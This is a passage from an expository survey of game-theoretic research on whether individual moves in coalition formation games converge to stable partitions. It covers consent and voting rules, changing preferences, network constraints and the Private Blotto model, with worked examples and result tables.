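Even when no liking is mutual, three players who start alone can cycle forever. If 1 likes 2, 2 likes 3 and 3 likes 1, then player 1 can join 2, who gains nothing from this and leaves to join 3, who then leaves to join 1, and so on. Brandt and colleagues proved that when everyone starts alone and no liking is mutual, every sequence of moves ends if and only if the game contains no ring, of any length, in which each player likes the next.

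If there are no rings, the players can be numbered so that each likes only players with higher numbers. In every group that forms, each member likes all the members with higher numbers, so only the highest-numbered member likes nobody in the group. The other members admit only newcomers they like, and since liking is never mutual, the newcomer does not like them back. The newcomer must therefore like the highest-numbered member, and gets 1/k in a group of k players.

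The proof uses two ordered lists. The first contains the numbers of the groups' tops, from highest to lowest, and it falls whenever a top leaves a group. If any other member leaves, this list stays the same, and the mover must join a smaller group because 1/k has to rise. The second list, of group sizes from smallest to largest, then rises. No partition can therefore recur, and the number of moves grows at most in proportion to n⁴. As with mutual friends, a well-chosen order is much faster. If the players move in order from the highest number to the lowest, they need at most n moves, and no group has more than two members.

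### Average liking without consent

Bilò, Fanelli and colleagues (2018), in *Nash Stable Outcomes in Fractional Hedonic Games*, studied symmetric games in which groups cannot refuse newcomers. A Nash stable partition may not exist when some values are negative, but putting everyone in one group is Nash stable when no values are negative.

This partition can have a low total payoff. Suppose 100 players stand in a row and each values only the players next to them, at 1. The average payoffs add up to 1.98 with everyone together, but to 50 if the players split into neighbouring pairs. With n players, the highest possible total is at most n − 1 times the total in any Nash stable partition. The best Nash stable partitions can be much better. When players are of two kinds, such as buyers and sellers, and each values only some members of the other kind, at 1 each, Bilò and colleagues proved that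 the highest possible total is at most 3% above that of the best Nash stable partition.

Even in these two-sided games, best responses can go on for ever, so the players may never get there on their own. Bilò and colleagues' example includes some buyers and sellers who do not value each other. According to *The Bakers and Millers Game with Restricted Locations* (2025), the result therefore does not carry over to games in which every player values everyone of the other kind.

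Leaving the player out of the average does not prevent cycles either. *Stable Outcomes in Modified Fractional Hedonic Games* (2018) contains a game with values of 0 and 1 in which best responses never end when seven players start together and an eighth starts alone. With negative values, this version may also have no Nash stable partition.

### Approve or disapprove

In the simplest rankings, each player only approves or disapproves of each group. Boehmer and Elkind proved that with these rankings, if everyone starts in one group and joining requires consent, the process ends after at most n moves.

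The first player to move leaves to be alone, and approves of that. Players who have not moved are still together in what remains of the original group, so each later mover either leaves to be alone or joins players who have already moved, and approves of the new group. Players who have already moved admit a newcomer only if they will still approve of their group afterwards. Everyone who has moved therefore stays satisfied, and each player moves at most once.

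The argument fails if everyone starts alone, because players can then end up in a group they disapprove of without having left another group. Brandt and colleagues give an example with three players. Player 1 approves only of the pair {1,2}, player 2 only of {2,3}, and player 3 only of {1,3}. Player 1 joins player 2, who disapproves of the pair but was no better off alone and so does not object. Player 2 then leaves to join player 3, and player 3 leaves to join player 1. Player 1 then leaves to join player 2 again, so the cycle can repeat forever.

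The only individually stable partition puts all three players together. None of them approves of it, but none gains by leaving to be alone, and they can never reach it from any other partition. Starting together therefore guarantees convergence here. When friendship is mutual, Brandt and colleagues' guarantee instead applies to players who start alone.

Convergence no longer depends on the starting partition if the members of each group always agree on whether they approve of that group. Everyone then ranks the approved groups above the disapproved ones, so the players share a common ranking of groups, and Caskurlu and Kizilkaya's sorted list of payoffs rises with every accepted move. In the example, players 1 and 2 disagree about the pair {1,2}, and the members of each of the other two pairs also disagree about their pair.

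## Consent, changing preferences and networks, from 2021

An additively separable game has a potential when values are symmetric, but two people often value each other differently. Several researchers have therefore looked for rules of movement that guarantee convergence even when values are asymmetric. Some let the affected groups vote on each move. Others let players change their minds about people who leave or join them, or allow a group only if a network connects its members.

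### Friends, enemies and votes

Brandt, Bullinger and Tappe (2022), in *Single-Agent Dynamics in Additively Separable Hedonic Games*, study games in which each player sees every other player as either a friend or an enemy. Three versions differ in how much friends and enemies count when there are n players:

| Game | Value of a friend | Value of an enemy |
|---|---|---|
| Friends and enemies | 1 | −1 |
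| Appreciation of friends | n | −1 |
| Aversion to enemies | 1 | −n |

In the second game, one friend outweighs any number of enemies, and in the third, one enemy outweighs any number of friends. Liking need not be mutual, so in all three games, if anyone can join any group, one player can keep following another who keeps leaving. Deciding whether such a game has a Nash stable partition is NP-complete.

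However, if joining a group requires its members' consent, every sequence of moves ends, whatever the starting partition. This is true of any additively separable game in which only one possible value is 0 or more, and the negative values can vary freely.

Suppose a player leaves a group of a members and joins another, which then has b members. The mover gains at least Δ, the smallest possible gain. The other b − 1 members of the new group have consented, so each must value the newcomer at x and gains x. Each of the a − 1 players left behind loses at most x. The total payoff therefore changes by at least Δ + x(b − a).

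A player can gain by moving while the total payoff falls, so total payoff is not a potential. For example, suppose four players are in one coalition, and each player's payoff is the number of friends in it minus the number of enemies. Player 1 likes player 2 and dislikes the other two, and everyone else likes player 1. Player 1 gains 1 by leaving to be alone, but the other three each lose 1, so the total falls by 2.

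But b − a is also the change in the number of pairs of players who share a group, which always lies between 0 and n(n − 1)/2. However long the sequence, the b − a terms cannot sum to less than −n(n − 1)/2, while the Δ terms keep accumulating. Total payoff has a maximum, so the moves must end. Brandt and colleagues call the counting step the Deviation Lemma. The argument also shows that total payoff minus x for every pair who share a group is an ordinary potential. In the example, the number of pairs falls from six to three, so this potential rises by 1 although the total payoff falls by 2.

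For ten players, the resulting limit is 225 moves in a game of friends and enemies, 1,440 with appreciation of friends and 1,035 with aversion to enemies. But when symmetric values come in many different sizes, the number of moves can grow exponentially, even if the receiving group consents to every move and no value is negative.

A cycle can occur even when players assign each other only two possible values, neither of them negative, as in the ring of three players who each like only the next one. If each player values the next one at 1 and the other at 0, a newcomer is worth 0 to the player who admits them, while the player left behind loses 1, so gains and losses no longer balance.

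If players need consent to leave but not to join, convergence is guaranteed only if just one possible value is 0 or less. Everyone left behind has then agreed to the departure and gains the same amount, so the counting works as before. If −1 and 0 are both possible values, three players can again form a cycle.

### Majority votes

Brandt and colleagues consider unanimity impractical for smaller groups and also study majority votes. Indifferent members abstain, and a tie allows the move.

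When the group a player leaves and the group they join both vote, every sequence of moves ends if players assign each other at most two different values, as in all three games in the table. This holds whether the groups vote separately or pool their votes. If friends are worth 1 and enemies −1, each vote in favour comes from someone who gains 1 and each vote against from someone who loses 1. A move that passes therefore cannot lower the other players' total payoff, and since the mover gains, the total payoff of all players is a potential. If the values of friends and enemies differ in size, the potential also needs a term that counts the pairs of players who share a group.

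When only the receiving group votes, there may be no stable partition. One example has four players with aversion to enemies, where player 1 dislikes player 2, player 3 dislikes player 4, and everyone likes everyone else. Players 1 and 3 would each rather be alone than with the player they dislike. If player 1 is with anyone other than player 2, player 2 wants to join them and gets in on a tied vote. Player 4 can join any pair that contains player 3 in the same way. In a stable partition, players 1 and 3 must therefore both be alone, but then player 1 gains by joining player 3. A majority vote in the abandoned group alone does not guarantee a stable partition either.

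Under appreciation of friends, requiring a majority vote in the receiving group guarantees convergence if all players start in one group. Players leave that group only when they have no friends left in it, and they go off alone, so the process ends after at most n moves.

With more than two possible values, moves can cycle even if both groups vote. Suppose five players in a ring each value the next player at 2, the one after that at −1, the one after that at −3 and the previous player at 1. If they start in {1,2}, {3,4}, {5}, player 5 joins players 1 and 2 for a gain of 1, with player 1 in favour and player 2 against. Player 2's payoff is now −2, so player 2 leaves to be alone, with player 5 in favour and player 1 against. The partition is now {5,1}, {3,4}, {2}, which has the same pattern as the first with a different player alone. After ten moves, the players are back in the original partition.

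This game has no partition that is stable under such votes, and deciding whether a given game has one is NP-complete. Bullinger (2022), in *Boundaries to Single-Agent Stability in Additively Separable Hedonic Games*, proved further hardness results for majority votes in restricted games. The same paper showed that deciding whether a game has a contractually Nash stable partition is also NP-complete. *Stability based on single-agent deviations in additively separable hedonic games* (2024), the journal version of Bullinger's work with Brandt and Tappe, reports this result too.

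Voting on newcomers is a realistic rule for clubs and shared flats, but voting on departures is harder to justify because, like a veto, it can trap people. If a player dislikes three companions who all like that player, the three vote against the departure, and the process can end with the player at a utility of −3. When only newcomers need approval, nobody ends up worse off than they would be alone.

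### Limits on group size

Many real groups also have a minimum and a maximum size. Bullinger, Dunajski and colleagues (2025), in *Single-Deviation Stability in Additively Separable Hedonic Games with Constrained Coalition Sizes*, give the example of hiking expeditions with four to seven participants per group. They study whether stable partitions exist and how hard they are to find, a separate question from whether the players' own moves converge.

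If values are symmetric and nobody may leave a group that is at its minimum size, each move still raises total payoff by twice the mover's gain. A Nash stable partition therefore exists whenever the players can be divided into groups of permitted sizes. Every sequence of improving moves also ends, because the size limits only remove moves.

If players may leave a group that is at its minimum size, there may be no stable partition of permitted sizes, even if moves need both groups' consent. Suppose four players must form groups of two or three. One popular player and each of the other three value each other at 1, and all other values are 0. The only permitted partitions consist of two pairs. A player in the pair without the popular player gains by joining the other pair, and the partner left behind is indifferent and does not object. That partner is now alone, below the minimum group size,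 and cannot join the other group, which is full. The process ends after one move, so the lack of a stable permitted partition does not come from a cycle.

Bullinger and colleagues also found an error in an older method for computing contractually individually stable partitions. Their corrected version works both with and without a maximum size.

### Resentment and appreciation

Boehmer and colleagues model two reactions to a player's move that can end run-and-chase. Under resentment, each player left behind lowers their value for the mover by 1. Under appreciation, each member of the group the mover joins raises their value for the mover by 1. The mover's values do not change.

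Suppose A values B at 3, B values A at −2, and they start together. The table follows the chase under each rule:

| Move | Resentment: A's value for B | Appreciation: B's value for A |
|---|---|---|
| Start, together | 3 | −2 |
| B leaves | 2 | −2 |
| A joins B | 2 | −1 |
| B leaves | 1 | −1 |
| A joins B | 1 | 0, so B stays |
| B leaves | 0, so A stops | |

Resentment ends with the two apart, and appreciation with the two together.

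The size of the reaction must not shrink. If A's value for B fell by 1, then by 1/2, then by 1/4 and so on, it would never drop below 1, and A would keep following B. The cycle would also continue if players instead lowered their values for the people they leave, because B would dislike A more after each departure.

### When changing values guarantee convergence

In additively separable games with resentment, every sequence of moves ends if joining a group requires its members' consent. Each departure lowers by 1 the value that those left behind place on the person leaving, so a player can be left only a limited number of times by people they do not dislike. After the last such departure, everyone left behind dislikes the person leaving and is better off without them. The receiving group has consented, so from then on no move harms anyone, just as when both groups must agree.

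The falling values only make groups that contain disliked people less attractive and never give anyone a new reason to move. The number of groups that each player would prefer to their current one, summed over all players, falls with every move, so the moves must end.

Resentment also guarantees convergence without anyone's consent if players never join a group they like less than being alone. If B keeps leaving A, B's value to A eventually falls so low that A would rather be alone than in any group that contains B. The guarantee holds whether players add or average their values for the other members. It covers all best responses, since a player can always choose to be alone and so never has a best response worse than being alone.

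Other improving moves can cycle when players rate a group by the average of their values for its other members. Boehmer and colleagues construct a six-player game with an 18-move cycle in which each player leaves every other player exactly once. Each repetition of the cycle lowers all values by 1, so the averages for all groups of two or more fall equally and each player still ranks those groups in the same order. Being alone is still worth 0, so after enough repetitions every player would do better alone, but no player in the sequence makes that move.

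For appreciation, the main positive result concerns additively separable games in which leaving a group requires consent. Two players who joined each other again and again would end up liking each other, and each would then veto the other's departure. Boehmer and colleagues summarise what they know for moves by one player as follows:

| Values | Reaction | Consent to join | Consent to leave | No consent |
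|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added | Resentment | always ends | unknown | unknown |
| Added | Resentment, never worse than alone | always ends | always ends | always ends |
| Added | Appreciation | unknown | always ends | unknown |
| Averaged | Resentment | unknown | unknown | can cycle |
| Averaged | Resentment, never worse than alone | always ends | always ends | always ends |
| Averaged | Appreciation | unknown | unknown | can cycle |

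If a repeating cycle exists in any of the four unknown cases for added values, one exists in all of them. Running a cycle backwards turns departures into arrivals, and with suitable starting values, a repeating cycle under resentment becomes one under appreciation.

Neither reaction helps if players care only about the size of their group, because it makes no difference to them who left or joined. The seven-player cycle in which players 1 and 2 keep changing groups therefore continues.

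### What players end up with

Boehmer and colleagues also simulated games with 50 players whose values for each other were random whole numbers from −100 to 100. The players started alone, needed nobody's consent and made improving moves at random. With fixed values, none of 100 games ended within 100,000 moves. With resentment or appreciation, all of them did. The table gives averages over a further 100 games, including a version with both reactions:

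| | Resentment | Appreciation | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves | 60,055 | 4,309 | 15,261 |
| Number of groups | 50 | 2.7 | 5.3 |
| Size of the largest group | 1 | 42.6 | 18.4 |
| Players worse off than alone, by their original values | 0 | 18.7 | 2.3 |
| Players who would want to move, by their original values | 50 | 22.2 | 10.2 |

The resentful players stopped moving only when everyone had been left so often that nobody liked anyone, and all of them were alone. By their original values, every one of them would still have wanted to move. Appreciation usually produced one huge group whose members liked only 59% of the others. In these games, the moves ended largely because the players' preferences had changed.

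The results were much better when players roughly agreed on who was desirable. Games then ended after about 1,000 moves on average, and only about five of the 50 players would have wanted to move by their original values. With 25 such players, games with random moves and fixed values sometimes ended too, and in those cases resentment led to the same or very similar groups, which were always stable by the original values. Changing values are therefore a reasonable model of how a process close to stability settles down. They are a less convincing explanation of stability among people who disagree strongly, because the model's players never forgive and their reactions never weaken.

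Values may also change for reasons unrelated to the moves. Frank, Novaković and Romen (2026), in *Stability Under Valuation Updates in Coalition Formation*, ask how hard it is to find a new stable partition close to the old one after each change. Their problem assumes that someone can rearrange the groups, and it leaves open whether the players would reach such a partition on their own.

### Groups that a network must connect

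*Individually Stable Dynamics in Coalition Formation over Graphs*, by Fanelli, Gourvès, Igarashi and Moscardelli, studies settings where people can work together only if they are linked in a network of contacts, directly or through other members of their group. Joining a group requires its members' consent. If a departure splits the remaining group into unconnected parts, each part becomes a separate group.

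The shape of the network matters, and the usual word for a closed chain of links is also "cycle". To keep the two ideas apart, a circuit will mean a closed chain of links, such as a triangle of three people who all know each other. A cycle is still a sequence of moves. The paper considers these networks:

- A path is a row of players, each linked to the next.
- A star has one central player who is linked to all the others, and no other links.
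- A tree is any connected network without circuits. Paths and stars are trees.

It combines them with four classes of preferences, each of which is a special case of the one before:

- General preferences can rank the permitted groups in any way.
- With individually rational preferences, no permitted group is worse than being alone.
- With monotone preferences, additional members never make a group worse.
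- With local additively separable preferences, players add up values that are never negative, and a value can be positive only between players who are directly linked.

The table shows when every sequence of moves ends:

| Network | General | Individually rational | Monotone | Local additively separable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a circuit | can cycle | can cycle | can cycle | can cycle |
| Tree | can cycle | can cycle | can cycle | always ends |
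| Path | can cycle | always ends from at most three groups, otherwise can cycle | always ends | always ends |
| Star | can cycle | always ends | always ends | always ends |

The triangle in the first row is the ring in which each of three players likes the next. If one link is missing, the two players at its ends cannot form a pair, and neither can have a positive value for the other, so the cycle disappears. But the players need not cycle when the network contains a circuit, because the three could also form a single coalition and stay in it.

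Stable partitions are easier to guarantee than convergence. An individually stable partition exists in every case in the table except when the network has a circuit and preferences are general.

### Why moves end on a star and on a path

On a star, every group with two or more members contains the centre. With individually rational preferences, nobody gains by leaving to be alone, so the outer players can only join the centre's group and never leave it. The centre must consent to each newcomer, so its payoff never falls. The centre can only move by joining an outer player who is alone, and each such move raises its payoff. It can therefore move to each outer player at most once, and between two such moves each outer player joins at most once, so the total number of moves is less than n².

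On a path, the groups are stretches of neighbouring players, and only a player at the end of a stretch can move to the next one. If no group is worse than being alone, nobody starts a new group, so the number of groups never rises. It must therefore stay the same throughout a cycle.

Suppose there is a cycle with monotone preferences, and let L be the leftmost player who moves in it. L moves to the group on the right and must later come back. Nobody to the left of L moves, so the group L returns to is unchanged, and L's new group must have become worse. Since new members never make a group worse, it must have lost the player at its right end, R, to the next group to the right.

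R must also return, because L will repeat this move in the next lap. R left while L was in the group but makes the final return after L has gone, so the group has fewer members on the left than when R left. R would not accept this unless the group to the right had also lost the player at its right end. The same reasoning applies to that player, and so on along the path. But the last player on the path has no group further to the right to join, so there cannot be a cycle.

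This argument gives no bound on the number of moves, and Fanelli and colleagues leave that question open. With local additively separable preferences, there are at most 2n² moves on a path. On other trees, the number can grow exponentially with the number of players, although Fanelli and colleagues conjecture that best responses converge much faster.

### A cycle on a tree

Monotone preferences no longer guarantee convergence if the path has branches. Let players 1, 2 and 3 each have a link to a host, T, and a link to a companion of their own, called C1, C2 and C3. Player 1 values player 2 at 2, player 2 values player 3 at 2, and player 3 values player 1 at 2. Each of the three values their own companion at 1, and all other values are 0. The three can meet only at T's:

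| Partition | Next move | Mover's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| {T,2}, {1,C1}, {3,C3}, {C2} | 1 joins {T,2} | 1 → 2 |
| {T,1,2}, {3,C3}, {C1}, {C2} | 2 joins C2 | 0 → 1 |
| {T,1}, {2,C2}, {3,C3}, {C1} | 3 joins {T,1} | 1 → 2 |
| {T,1,3}, {2,C2}, {C1}, {C3} | 1 joins C1 | 0 → 1 |
| {T,3}, {1,C1}, {2,C2}, {C3} | 2 joins {T,3} | 1 → 2 |
| {T,2,3}, {1,C1}, {C2}, {C3} | 3 joins C3 | 0 → 1 |

The sixth move returns the players to the first row. The network has no circuit, but the preferences form one, because each of the three players likes the next. This cycle could not occur if players could value only those they were directly linked to. As with most earlier cycles, a different order of moves ends it. In the second row, player 3 could join T, 1 and 2, and players 1, 2 and 3 would then all be with their favourite.

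Moves can also cycle on a star, but with general preferences this happens only if some players start in groups they like less than being alone. From any other starting partition, every sequence of moves ends, and its length again grows at most in proportion to n².

The connection rule is realistic for hierarchies such as chains of command. It is less useful for friendships, where triangles of people who all know each other are common and one triangle is enough for a cycle. The preference classes are also restrictive. All but the general one assume that nobody finds any permitted group worse than being alone, which excludes dislike strong enough to make someone leave.

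Convergence does not ensure a good outcome either. Suppose four players are linked in a path, and neighbours value each other at 1. If they start as two pairs of neighbours, the total payoff is 4. Neither middle player gains by switching coalitions, because each would swap one neighbour for another. If all four formed one coalition, the total would be 6 and nobody would be worse off, but no single player can merge the two pairs.

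## Players who care about every group, from 2023

Players in a hedonic game care only about their own group. That assumption suits flatmates, but not people who join a group to influence something. A campaigner who works on one issue, for example, still cares how the other issues turn out. *Private Blotto* (Donahue and Kleinberg, 2023) models this situation. It is named after Colonel Blotto, a game Émile Borel proposed in 1921, in which two commanders divide their troops among several battlefields. In the new game, each soldier chooses a battlefield individually, with no commander.

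Each player has a bias, which is a number on a line, and joins one of M items, such as a political issue or a post on X that volunteers can annotate through Community Notes. An item's outcome is the mean of its players' biases under one rule and the median under the other. A player's cost is the sum of the distances between their bias and each item's outcome, plus a fixed cost c for each empty item. Players can move without anyone's consent. Players in Milchtaich and Winter's model also have positions on a line, but here they want outcomes near their own position, even at items they have not joined.

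Most of the results concern two types of player, A and B, whose biases we can assume are 1 apart. Under the mean rule, each A's loss from an item is then the share of Bs there, and each B's loss is the share of As. Under the median rule, the majority wins the item, each member of the minority loses 1, and everybody loses 1/2 in a tie.

### Four players who never settle

Suppose three As and one B choose between two items under the mean rule, and no item may be left empty. The As want to maximize the sum of the two A-shares, and B wants to minimize it.

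| Item 1 | Item 2 | Sum of A-shares | Next move |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, A | A, B | 1 + 1/2 = 3/2 | an A to item 2 |
| A | A, A, B | 1 + 2/3 = 5/3 | B to item 1 |
| A, B | A, A | 1/2 + 1 = 3/2 | an A to item 1 |
| A, A, B | A | 2/3 + 1 = 5/3 | B to item 2 |

If the same A makes the first and third moves, the fourth move restores the starting partition. Each move gains the mover 1/6 and is a best response.

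The first move would make no sense in a hedonic game, because the mover leaves an item where everybody agrees with them for one where a third of the players do not. They move because the item they leave stays entirely A, while their arrival raises the A-share at the other item from 1/2 to 2/3. B then leaves the second item, where B is outnumbered two to one, and joins the single A at the first.

The only other arrangement with no empty item has three As at one item and B at the other. The As' shares then sum to 1, and any A can raise the sum to 3/2 by joining B, so no arrangement is stable. In each row of the table, only one type wants to move, so changing the order of moves cannot end the cycle either.

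The ban on empty items doesn't need to be a separate rule if c is at least 1/2. One player can improve the outcome at another item by at most 1/2, so nobody gains by leaving an item empty. But if c is 1/12 or less, all four players can settle at one item and leave the other empty.

The cycle reflects opposed interests. The A-share and the B-share at an item sum to 1, so the costs of an A and a B always sum to 2 here, and B loses whatever an A gains. With symmetric additively separable preferences, by contrast, the other players together gain as much as the mover. In this game, the sum of A-shares rises when an A moves and falls when B does. The game also fails Monderer and Shapley's test, because the four gains of 1/6 around the cycle sum to 2/3 instead of zero.

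Opposed interests do not always produce a cycle. If one A and one B are at each of the two items, the A-shares sum to 1. An A who moved would lower the sum to 2/3, and a B who moved would raise it to 4/3, so everybody stays.

### When a stable arrangement exists

Without a potential to maximize, a proof has to deal with the arrangements directly. To show that a game has a stable arrangement, one constructs it and checks every possible move. To show that it has none, one finds a profitable move from every arrangement. Donahue and Kleinberg's results depend on the rule and on the number of players:

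| Number of players | Mean rule | Median rule |
|---|---|---|
| At least M, with c at least 1/2 | can fail for arbitrarily large numbers | fails only for some numbers up to 2M |
| Two, with more than two items | always exists | always exists |
| Three, with more than three items | always exists | can fail |
| Four or more, but fewer than M | can fail | can fail |

Under the mean rule with two items, no arrangement is stable when the numbers of As and Bs are both odd and differ by two, as with 3 and 1, 5 and 3, or 101 and 99. The proof first compares the items in pairs. If one item has at least two more players than the other, some player at the larger item usually gains by moving to the smaller one, where a single player has more influence. These comparisons show that in a stable arrangement, the number of As at each item is within 1 of an even split, and so is the number of Bs.

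For five As and three Bs, that leaves two possible arrangements, with the extra A and the extra B either at the same item or at different items. In the first, a B gains by moving to the other item, and in the second, an A does. Each move leads to the other arrangement, so the players cycle as they do in the four-player case.

However, the gains shrink quickly as the number of players grows. If there are n players per item on average, each move in the chase gains the mover 1/((n − 1)n(n + 1)). This is 1/6 for four players, 1/60 for eight and about one millionth for 200. Even a tiny penalty for moving would stop the chase in a large population, so persistent instability under the mean rule matters more as a theoretical result than as a prediction about large groups.

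The instability also depends on players being indivisible. If each type could divide its effort freely among the items, an even split would always be stable. Giving the items unequal weights can also produce stability. In the four-player game, suppose that item 2 counts less than two thirds as much as item 1, and that the penalty for leaving it empty is large enough. Then one A can stay at item 2 while the others stay at item 1, because B no longer gains by following. Donahue and Kleinberg prove that, for any numbers of As and Bs on two items, some choice of weights gives a stable arrangement.

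### The median rule

The four-player chase also occurs under the median rule. With two As at one item and an A and a B at the other, the As win the first item and tie the second. If an A moves from the first item to the second, the As win both. B then moves to the item with a single A and ties it. The remaining arrangement, with B alone at one item, is also unstable.

With more players, such failures are confined to a bounded region. If there is at least one B and the As are the larger type, no stable arrangement exists when two conditions hold:

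- The As outnumber the Bs by at least M.
- There are at most 2M players in total.

The exception is when there are exactly twice as many players as items and an even number of each type. For example, six As and two Bs on four items can settle in pairs of the same type. For two items, the region contains only the case of three As and one B. For three items, it contains four As with one B and five As with one B.

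This differs slightly from the published definition. In both the preprint and the 2025 AAAI version, Donahue and Kleinberg require the As to outnumber the Bs by more than M. Their definition would exclude four As and one B on three items, which they list as unstable, and the four-player game. It would also include eight As and two Bs on five items, who can settle in pairs.

If the As' overall majority is at least M, no stable arrangement can leave them tied or one player behind at any item. Suppose one did. One more A would improve the outcome at that item, so no other item can have a spare A. The As would then be ahead by at most one at each of the other M − 1 items, and their overall majority would be less than M.

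At every item, the As must therefore be either ahead or behind by at least two. Suppose they are ahead by exactly one at some item. One more B would tie it, so all the Bs must already be there, and every other item must have at least two As to keep the Bs from moving to it. That takes at least 2M + 1 players. Since there are at most 2M, every item must be won by a margin of at least two, so each has exactly two players, both of the same type.

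With more than 2M players, a stable arrangement always exists, but it can be very lopsided. Suppose 100 As and four Bs choose among three items. If two Bs choose each of two items and all the As choose the third, this is stable, because one A who joins two Bs still loses. The Bs win two of the three items, although the As could win all three if six of them moved together. Under the mean rule, any stable arrangement would have 33 or 34 As at each item.

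Donahue and Kleinberg measure this imbalance by adding up how far the numbers of As and Bs at each item are from an even split. The total in the example is 136, but under the mean rule it can't exceed 2M, which is six for three items. They conclude that designers should prefer a rule like the mean to spread attention evenly, and a rule like the median for stability with many players. Real systems such as Community Notes combine ratings in more complicated ways than either.

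Unequal importance can help under the mean rule, but under the median rule it can eliminate stable arrangements. Three As and three Bs on four equally important items have a stable arrangement in which two items have one A and one B each, and the other two have one player each. If one item becomes even slightly more important, no arrangement is stable.

### A stable arrangement that nobody reaches

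Players may not reach a stable arrangement even when one exists. *Reverse Gerrymandering* (Lev and Lewenberg, 2019) shows this with a cycle for five As and three Bs. In its model, voters move between districts to win as many districts as possible for their side. With two candidates and ties counted as half a win, this is the median rule.

One district starts with three A voters and one B voter, and the other starts with two of each. An A voter moves from the first district to the second, which gives the As a majority in both. A B voter then moves from the second district to the first, which leaves the first tied and the second with three As and one B. Two more moves complete the cycle.

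Putting all the As in one district and all the Bs in the other would be stable, but improving moves cannot lead to this or any other stable arrangement. In this game, an arrangement is stable only if both districts are won by at least two votes, and an improving move under the median rule always leaves the district the mover joins tied or won by a single vote. Players who do not start in a stable arrangement therefore never stop moving.

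Lev and Lewenberg also limit the size of districts. In three of the four versions of their model, including this one, a potential exists again if the largest and smallest permitted sizes differ by one, so every sequence of moves ends. With two candidates, the number of tied districts serves as a potential. Every district has s or s + 1 voters, and a voter can move only from a larger district to a smaller one. Each improving move breaks one tie and creates none if s is even, and creates one tie and breaks none if s is odd. The number of ties therefore always falls or always rises, so there can be no more moves than districts. If the permitted sizes differ by two or more, cycles such as the one with eight voters are possible.

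In Lev and Lewenberg's simulations, cycles were rare. They ran 1,000 games of 53 voters in each of 320 settings, including games with more than two candidates, and slightly less than 0.66% failed to settle. Almost all the others ended within 13 moves. On average, 57% of the starting arrangements were already stable, so in many games no voter moved.

### Fewer players than items

If there are fewer players than items, some item is always empty, and the outcome depends on c. When two players of opposite types share an item, each has a cost of 1/2 plus c for the additional empty item. When they are apart, each has a cost of 1. Both therefore prefer to share when c is below 1/2 and to be apart when it is above 1/2. Although they disagree about every outcome, they agree on whether to share an item, so they always settle.

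Under the median rule, best responses among three players may never converge. Suppose two As and one B choose among four or more items, with c between 0 and 1/2. If B shares an item with one A, the other A joins them, because together the As win the item outright. B is then outvoted and has no influence there, so it moves to an empty item. One of the As follows B to force a tie, and the cycle repeats. All three moves are best responses. The only other arrangement, with everybody apart, is also unstable because an A and the B would rather share an item.

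Under the mean rule, an outvoted player still has some influence, and three players always have a stable arrangement, even if all their biases differ. The proof is a short case analysis:

1. If the two players whose biases are furthest apart would rather not share an item, no other pair would either, and everybody being apart is stable.
2. If those two want to share and the third player does not want to join them, that arrangement is stable.
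3. If the third player does want to join, all three together is stable.

The last case needs an argument because one of the outer two players might want to leave. A player gains by joining the other two only if c is less than a third of the distance between the player's bias and the average of theirs, and gains by leaving them only if c is more than that. The third player's bias lies between the other two, so it is closer to their average than either outer player's bias is to the average of the remaining two. Any c low enough for the third player to join is therefore too low for an outer player to leave. This argument compares thresholds instead of using a potential function.

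The mean rule also fails with four or more players. With three As, one B and at least five items, the original four-player cycle recurs if c is between 1/12 and 1/6. Each A would rather help outnumber B than occupy an empty item, unless two As are already with B, so one A always stays at another item and B can move there. If c is at least 1/2, however, both rules have a stable arrangement with every player at a different item. Donahue and Kleinberg therefore suggest that platforms draw attention to posts nobody has labelled, to increase the penalty for leaving them empty.
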